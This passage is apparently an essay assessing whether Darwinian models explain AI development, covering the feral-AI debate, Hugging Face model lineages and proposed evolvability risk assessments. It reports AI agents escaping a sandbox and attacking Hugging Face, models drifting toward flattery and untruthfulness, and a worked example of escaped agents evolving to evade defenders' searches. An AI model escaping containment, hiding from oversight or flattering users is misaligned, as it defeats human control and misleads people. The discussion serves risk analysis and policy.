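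The two sides also disagreed about the original paper's question of whether we are approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the coronavirus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, unlike any AI system. Müller and colleagues replied that they were referring to the routes by which animal viruses reach people, which were known beforehand and which stricter regulation could have constrained. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to foresee.

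### Facts, words and precaution

Several of these disputes persist because the two sides use the same words differently. Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes the most confusion. An evolved animal has drives that operate in every situation, including a deep impulse to preserve itself. A programmed goal is narrow, depends on context and involves no sense of self, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He thinks people who speak of an AI system's goals start out meaning programmed goals and end up attributing animal drives to the system.

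Readers of his essay objected that agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and that OpenAI's agents had just broken out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can do serious harm while pursuing a task. It doesn't show that they have animal-like drives, and selection over generations had no evident part in it. Researchers can test whether a system keeps the same aims when its task and surroundings change, whatever they decide to call a goal.

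People could agree on the facts and still disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues invoke the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because experts disagree about the danger and some expect society to collapse, Müller and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

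Boudry answers that this principle covers the risks of a technology but not the risks of doing without it. He blames it for delays to nuclear power, which led to deaths from air pollution, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He allows for a narrower principle against catastrophe, which he credits to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

Boudry's examples all concern technologies with large benefits, so they count most strongly against broad restrictions, such as a ban on publishing weights. They hardly count against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, since few people would miss such agents. Boudry supports that ban, as do Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who want controls on replication itself. The two sides are closer on what to prohibit first than the tone of their exchange suggests.

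They disagree more about what would happen after a release. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, and agrees that trying to wipe it out would favour the versions that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that humans exterminated several large animals, but says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face opposition from well-behaved AI systems. A commenter on his earlier essay added that feral AI would not start from nothing, just as feral dogs, which descend from animals that people made friendly, still wag their tails.

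These comparisons are reassuring only if defenders stay roughly level with attackers. Boudry accepts that defenders might fall behind a system that improved itself very fast, but he finds that scenario very implausible. The history of computer viruses is no test of that scenario, because people write most viruses and people improve slowly.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, try to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems something an inspector could check. They propose five questions about any AI system together with the tools around it. Can it start new copies of itself? Do its prompts, memories, code or weights persist and get passed on? Does anything modify them? Do rewards, markets or survival favour some versions over others? Can it act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots? They would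 have developers keep records of descent for all these components, and would forbid the release of any system that could deploy itself without supervision.

For many ordinary systems, the answer to four of the five questions would already be yes. A coding agent that keeps notes between sessions, revises them, competes for customers and uses a browser lacks only the ability to start copies of itself unsupervised. It is therefore mainly the first question that separates a domesticated system from a potentially feral one. Rana and Singh's list identifies what to measure, but they don't say how much of each property is too much.

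## What a Darwinian model still explains

Social scientists argued over whether firms, customs and languages evolve by natural selection long before anyone asked the same about chatbots. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, defend the idea in a strong form. They start from what they call a complex population system, whose members are similar but not identical, can die or fall apart, and compete for locally scarce resources. The members can also keep solutions that work and pass them on. Both amoebas and business firms fit this description.

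Hodgson and Knudsen argue that a full explanation of how such a system changes has to say where new variety comes from, how members retain and pass on useful solutions, and why some members last longer or leave more copies than others. By their definition, any account of that last point is an account of selection. Adam Smith and other early writers on society had shown that orderly results can arise without anyone planning them, but in Hodgson and Knudsen's view they said little about why some of those results survive and spread while others disappear. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that Darwin's principles of variation, inheritance and selection are always necessary for explaining such systems but never sufficient.

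AI assistants roughly meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution. They differ from one another, they compete for customers and computing time, later ones inherit solutions from earlier ones, and companies switch old ones off.

### The charge of emptiness

Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be “Generalized” and of what use would this be?*, reply that the principles of variation, inheritance and selection aren't distinctively Darwinian. In the early twentieth century, Darwin's followers had several rivals who could accept all three in some form. Neo-Lamarckians thought that organisms pass on acquired traits, supporters of orthogenesis thought that variation runs in fixed directions, and saltationists thought that new kinds of organism arise in sudden leaps. From the mid-1930s, biologists settled the dispute by specifying that random mutation and recombination supply the variation,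 natural selection gives evolution its main direction, and geographic barriers split populations.

An AI laboratory fits the theories of evolution that Darwinism defeated fairly closely. It passes on traits its models have acquired, changes models in chosen directions, and sometimes redesigns one in a single step. It could therefore satisfy all three general Darwinian principles while relying on processes that modern Darwinians say are mostly absent from nature.

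Levit, Hossfeld and Witt also object that generalized Darwinists start with general principles and look for things in the economy that match, whereas biologists worked up to their principles from fossils and genetics. Starting with the principles invites generalized Darwinists to notice what fits and ignore the rest. So far, the critics say, the method has mostly produced pairs, such as firms and routines or states and laws, in which one thing competes and the other carries information.

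Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, go further and call the approach "both restrictive and empty". They think it is empty because it reduces Darwinism to an abstraction, and restrictive because it excludes orthogenesis and similar theories without examining whether they suit economics. These charges conflict, since principles compatible with orthogenesis can't exclude it. A better version of the complaint might be that the principles exclude nothing, but the name "Darwinism" discourages people from considering alternatives.

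Hodgson and Knudsen can answer that they never claimed the principles were sufficient, and that a checklist can be useful even if it explains nothing by itself. For example, if someone says that chatbots flatter because users like flattery, we can use the checklist to ask whether companies retrained their models or whether flattering models displaced blunt ones. Reydon (2025) similarly suggests that people who take evolutionary theory into other fields share a general style of thinking and aren't simply applying an accepted theory. That describes much of the writing on AI evolution well. Such a style can suggest hypotheses, but they still need evidence. According to *Toward Generalized Evolutionism*, Hodgson and Knudsen's insistence on generalized Darwinism has overshadowed their more specific arguments.

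Some definitions of natural selection are also broad enough to leave out reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents simulations of natural selection in populations whose members never reproduce. Its definition requires only that the mix of types changes because of how the types fare in their environment. If the flattering assistant Sweet gains users over a year and its blunt rival Plain doesn't, that counts as Darwinian evolution under this definition, even if the laboratory builds nothing new. Adopting the definition would end the dispute about whether AI models reproduce, but it wouldn't explain where better assistants come from.

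### Units and accumulation

Richard Lewontin, whose three conditions Hendrycks and others borrow, himself argued against the idea of cultural evolution. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture* recounts how he and the historian Joseph Fracchia questioned in 1999 whether we can treat something like the idea of monotheism as a "cultural unit". To count how often an idea leaves copies, we have to know where it begins and ends, and it isn't obvious that two believers who disagree about the nature of God hold copies of the same idea.

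This objection applies only partly to AI. A file of weights has clear boundaries, and a computer can check whether two files are identical, but habits are harder to count. An assistant's measured rate of flattery depends on which conversations the laboratory tests and on who judges them, because one judge may call a reply tactful and another may call it flattery.

*Culture does evolve*, a reply to Fracchia and Lewontin, argues that evolutionary theory has reconciled the study of particular histories with general explanation, for cultures as well as species. This doesn't solve the problem of units, but it suggests a practical test of whether counting them helps explain a particular history. By that test, the model has done poorly in the social sciences. *Hanging on to the Edges*, a book of essays, observes that although the ideas are about forty years old, journals of sociology, politics and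 history aren't full of calculations of cultural fitness or heritability, while biology journals are full of the genetic equivalents. But customs leave poor records, so this may partly reflect a lack of data.

Gabora (2012), in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, makes a different objection. Natural selection explains how organisms accumulate change even though each generation loses the traits it acquired in life. She argues that culture doesn't need this explanation because it has no mechanism for discarding acquired change. AI doesn't need it either, because a company can save whatever it wants from one model for the next. If the Darwinian model is useful for AI, it must be for explaining something other than how systems can keep improving.

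### Families of models on Hugging Face

Developers who publish an open model on Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, can record which existing model they started from, so the descent of these models is better documented than that of most customs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and connected parents to offspring in family trees. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. One tree starts with an IBM language model and has 147 members over five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 direct offspring, five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have offspring of their own.

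Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata rather than their weights. The metadata is a list of labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each list, with terms that few models use counting more heavily, and scored the match between two models from 0 to 1. They also tried two other measures and applied all three to model cards, the longer descriptions that developers write for users. The six comparisons gave the same general picture. The researchers used only fine-tuning and left out merges, in which a developer combines several models, so that each model had one parent.

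Models in the same family resembled one another considerably more than two models picked at random, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. So offspring do resemble their own ancestors more than they resemble models in general, which Hendrycks's argument needed but didn't establish. This is an easy test, though, because a random pair might be a chatbot and an image classifier. A harder test would compare chatbots only with chatbots from other families.

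The pattern differs from biological descent in that sibling models on Hugging Face resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would not produce this. Suppose a model has 100 traits and each of its offspring changes ten of them at random. Each then shares 90 traits with the parent, but two offspring share only about 81 with each other, because their changes mostly affect different traits. Changes in a common direction can produce the observed pattern. If both offspring change the same ten traits in the same way, they share all 100 with each other and only 90 with the parent.

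Record-keeping may account for some of this result. A fine-tuned model's metadata includes a label naming its parent, so siblings share a label that the parent lacks. Fine-tuning software also often writes the model card, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards that mention automatic generation. Siblings could therefore have similar metadata and model cards even if training had changed their behaviour in quite different ways.

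Laufer and colleagues also followed single traits from parent to offspring. About 15 per cent of offspring had a different licence from their parent. The researchers checked which way the change usually went between each pair of common licences, then looked for the single ordering of the 20 most common licences that fitted the most changes. The best ordering fitted 84 per cent of the changes, compared with about half if the changes were random. Licences tended to change from restrictive ones, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, possibly in breach of the original terms. Offspring also listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted towards English, and their model cards were about half as long.

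The researchers call these trends "drift", biologists' word for random change. They suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs the threat of legal enforcement. That pressure acts on the people who make the offspring, and it doesn't show that permissively licensed models have more offspring than others. In the Price equation, a licence change between parent and offspring belongs in the transmission term, not the selection term.

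The trees also omit any relationship that developers didn't record. Two Qwen models of different sizes, for example, count as separate families because the company released each as a base model. Closed models such as those behind ChatGPT aren't on the site.

### Working out descent

Even if developers change AI models on purpose, pass on what earlier models acquired, and decide which ones continue, the Darwinian model might still help with five tasks. The most modest is working out which systems descend from which.

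Evolutionary methods can help historians of engineering where records are incomplete. Scholars of medieval manuscripts reason that if two copies contain the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied a common source. Similarly, a model that repeats another's peculiar errors has probably learned from it or from the same source. Shared useful traits are much weaker evidence of a connection, because two unrelated laboratories may each retrain their assistants to be blunt.

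The records do have gaps. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same Hugging Face data to study vision-language models, which process images as well as text. About 60 per cent of them had no recorded parent. Yet many vision-language models reuse an existing language model, so some of these apparent founders probably have ancestors. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same base, so this transfer might serve as a test of kinship.

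*The Selfish Machine* describes companies borrowing from one another, which mixes these lines of descent, so a tree can't represent them accurately. Shared errors can still show who borrowed from whom.

The Darwinian model also predicts that quirks will be nested. A family of AI models will share some quirks, and a branch within it will share those and a few more. Viewing each AI model as a fresh design gives no reason to expect this. But the prediction depends only on copying with changes, so it would hold even without selection, if every AI model had the same number of offspring.

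### Selection and redesign

An industry's output per worker can rise through improvement, when its firms get better, or through selection, when the better firms grow at the expense of the others. Economists who study productivity calculate the two contributions separately. The Price equation does this for AI assistants and their successors, but it adds no predictions.

A Darwinian model can still prevent the mistake of assuming that Hugging Face must become more open if models switch only from restrictive to permissive licences. Suppose that five models have restrictive licences and six offspring each, while five have permissive licences and two offspring each. Ten of the 30 offspring of the restrictive models switch to a permissive licence, and none switch the other way. Half of the 40 offspring then have permissive licences, the same share as among the parents. The share did not rise because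 the restrictive models had more offspring, which offset the switches. The Hugging Face data include each model's number of offspring, so researchers could do this calculation with real figures.

Levit, Hossfeld and Witt suggest that learning, experiment and inventiveness may matter more to economic change than abstract Darwinian principles do. For AI companies, the same calculation could measure how much of a change came from selection and how much from everything else, but not how much of the remainder was due to foresight.

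### Results that nobody chose

Optimisation theory already explains many unwanted traits. A model trained to raise a score that doesn't quite measure what the laboratory wants may learn to raise it in unwanted ways. Lo and Zhao cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that stronger optimisation against a learned reward model can widen the gap between the score and real quality. This effect is enough to explain why El and Zou's models became less truthful when trained on an audience's approval, so the Darwinian model adds nothing there.

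Economists would look at incentives. If flattery keeps customers, companies have a reason to supply it, and a company that refuses may lose business to the others. The whole industry can end up supplying flattery even if nobody wants that outcome.

These explanations assume that a training procedure or a manager responds to a signal, but selection can work without such a response. When Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues simulated a market that charged for length, answers became shorter although the agents never learned the rules or their own results. If agents changed only in response to incentives they knew about, we would expect no change. Some economists have long argued that competition can eliminate unprofitable firms even if no firm calculates correctly, which is also a selection argument.

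Real companies watch their sales, so both processes could be at work. Turnover is one way to tell them apart. Managers responding to incentives can make every assistant more flattering without any assistant losing customers, whereas selection requires some assistants to lose market share or disappear. If flattery rose across an industry while market shares hardly moved, selection among assistants would be a poor explanation.

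The two approaches also differ on what happens when a laboratory's tests have the wrong target. Optimisation alone moves the AI model to that target and leaves it there, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model, selection can slowly correct the population. Economists would expect a similar correction because dissatisfied customers leave, so Lo and Zhao's model mainly adds a prediction about speed. Nobody has yet tested this on commercial models.

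### Traits carried along with others

Biologists say that a gene hitchhikes when it spreads because it sits close to a useful gene on the same chromosome. In the running example, flattery might spread in the same way if the laboratory builds successor models from Sweet because Sweet happens to write the best computer code.

An engineer would first look for a trade-off, such as the one between brevity and accuracy in Pilgrim's market. A trade-off should appear wherever people build similar systems, whereas a hitchhiking trait should appear only among descendants of the model that first combined the two traits. If good coders flatter only in Sweet's lineage, common descent is the better explanation, since an engineering trade-off by itself wouldn't produce that pattern.

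Common descent also affects how we count evidence. Suppose a researcher tests 20 good coding models and finds that 18 of them flatter users. If all 18 descend from Sweet, the apparently strong link between coding and flattery may come from one accident in Sweet's training, and the 18 models are closer to one observation than to 18.

In Cebrian's study, 94.5 per cent (1,005 of 1,063) of the fine-tuned models that could process images had a parent that already could. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunings of text-only models produced a model that could process images. Cebrian compares this pattern to the founder effect in biology, in which a few individuals start a new population and their descendants inherit whatever traits they happened to have.

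Engineering constraints explain the percentages equally well. A text-only model has no component that converts images into a form it can process, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add one. Cebrian himself points out that vision requires extra data, connections between the vision and language components, and different tests.

The founder effect matters more for the other traits that spread. One model, donut-base, was the parent in 28 per cent of the fine-tunings from one vision-language model to another, and the top three parents accounted for 49 per cent. If these three had some odd habit, about half of the recorded offspring would have started with it. The Darwinian model predicts that habits can spread this way, but the evidence is still indirect, because Cebrian's data consist of labels and family links and can't show whether any habit did.

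### If people lose control of copying

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that AI systems reproducing outside human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is. The Darwinian model can't settle this because it predicts what would happen if humans lost control, not whether they will.

Suppose some self-copying agents have escaped, and defenders search for them once a month. Each search deletes 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a variant that hides better. Both types multiply at the same rate between searches. If one copy in a thousand is the variant at the start, the variant will outnumber the ordinary type by about three to one after five searches. This happens even if no agent wants to survive or understands that anyone is looking for it.

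The main rival to the Darwinian explanation of hiding is instrumental convergence, which also predicts that agents will hide to protect themselves. On that account, a capable agent would hide from the start because it can foresee the search. Selection would make even simple agents better at hiding, but only gradually, after searches had removed those that hid poorly. Monthly samples of escaped agents could distinguish the two explanations.

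Models of epidemics or computer worms are another rival to Darwinian ones. They can forecast the number of copies, but a population of identical copies can grow without evolving. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because their copies don't vary. Model weights also copy exactly, so an escaped AI agent would spread more like a worm than a species unless something altered its prompts, notes, code or weights and the copies kept the changes. Simulations such as Tierra show that digital copies can evolve once they vary, but nobody has reported an evolving population of escaped AI agents.

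### An evolvability assessment

Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" based on their five questions, which concern copying, inheritance, modification, selection and access to the outside world. It covers the model together with its memory, tools and permissions, because a system may change even when the model's weights are frozen. Existing assessments focus on areas such as capability, intended use and security, and can miss the point at which a single system becomes a population.

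Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run, and can combine this with updates to the underlying model. It therefore varies and keeps its changes, but if it never leaves lasting copies of itself, it is one individual that learns, not a lineage. An ordinary test of its abilities would not show which of the two it is.

They would also attach conditions to release. Systems could not obtain cloud computers for themselves, and each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Agents would run in isolated environments, an independent party would log their riskier actions, and developers would have to show that shutdown still works in unfamiliar conditions. A security engineer might ask for most of this without using a Darwinian model. The model adds reasons to keep records of descent and to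 watch for changes that persist between versions. Rana and Singh also think that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist and combine across deployments.

The Hugging Face data suggest that voluntary records of descent would not last. Model cards shrink by about half from parent to offspring, many vision-language models list no parent, and some developers drop licence terms they were supposed to pass on. Records that software creates and signs automatically would probably survive better than records people have to write. Rana and Singh would impose the duty only on developers of high-impact systems, and they report no test of the assessment on real systems.

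| Possible gain | Evidence so far | Rival explanation | What the Darwinian model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing descent | Family resemblance in the metadata of 1.86 million open models | Engineering history, from release records | Nested quirks that can reveal unrecorded ancestors; this needs copying but not selection |
| Separating selection from redesign | Invented examples, and licence changes on Hugging Face that belong to transmission | Economists' split between firms that improve and firms that grow | No extra prediction, but a guard against misreading averages |
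| Explaining results nobody chose | A simulated market in which uninformed agents came to write shorter, less accurate answers | Incentives, or training towards a flawed score | Change without anyone responding to a signal, provided there is turnover |
| Explaining traits carried along with others | A few parent models account for about half of recorded vision-language fine-tunings; nobody has checked which habits spread | Engineering trade-offs between traits | Traits that go together in one lineage and not in others |
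| Predicting what follows if control of copying lapses | Simulations such as Tierra; no known case outside them | Instrumental convergence, or the spread of identical copies | Gradual improvement at spreading and hiding, even in simple systems without goals, if copies vary |
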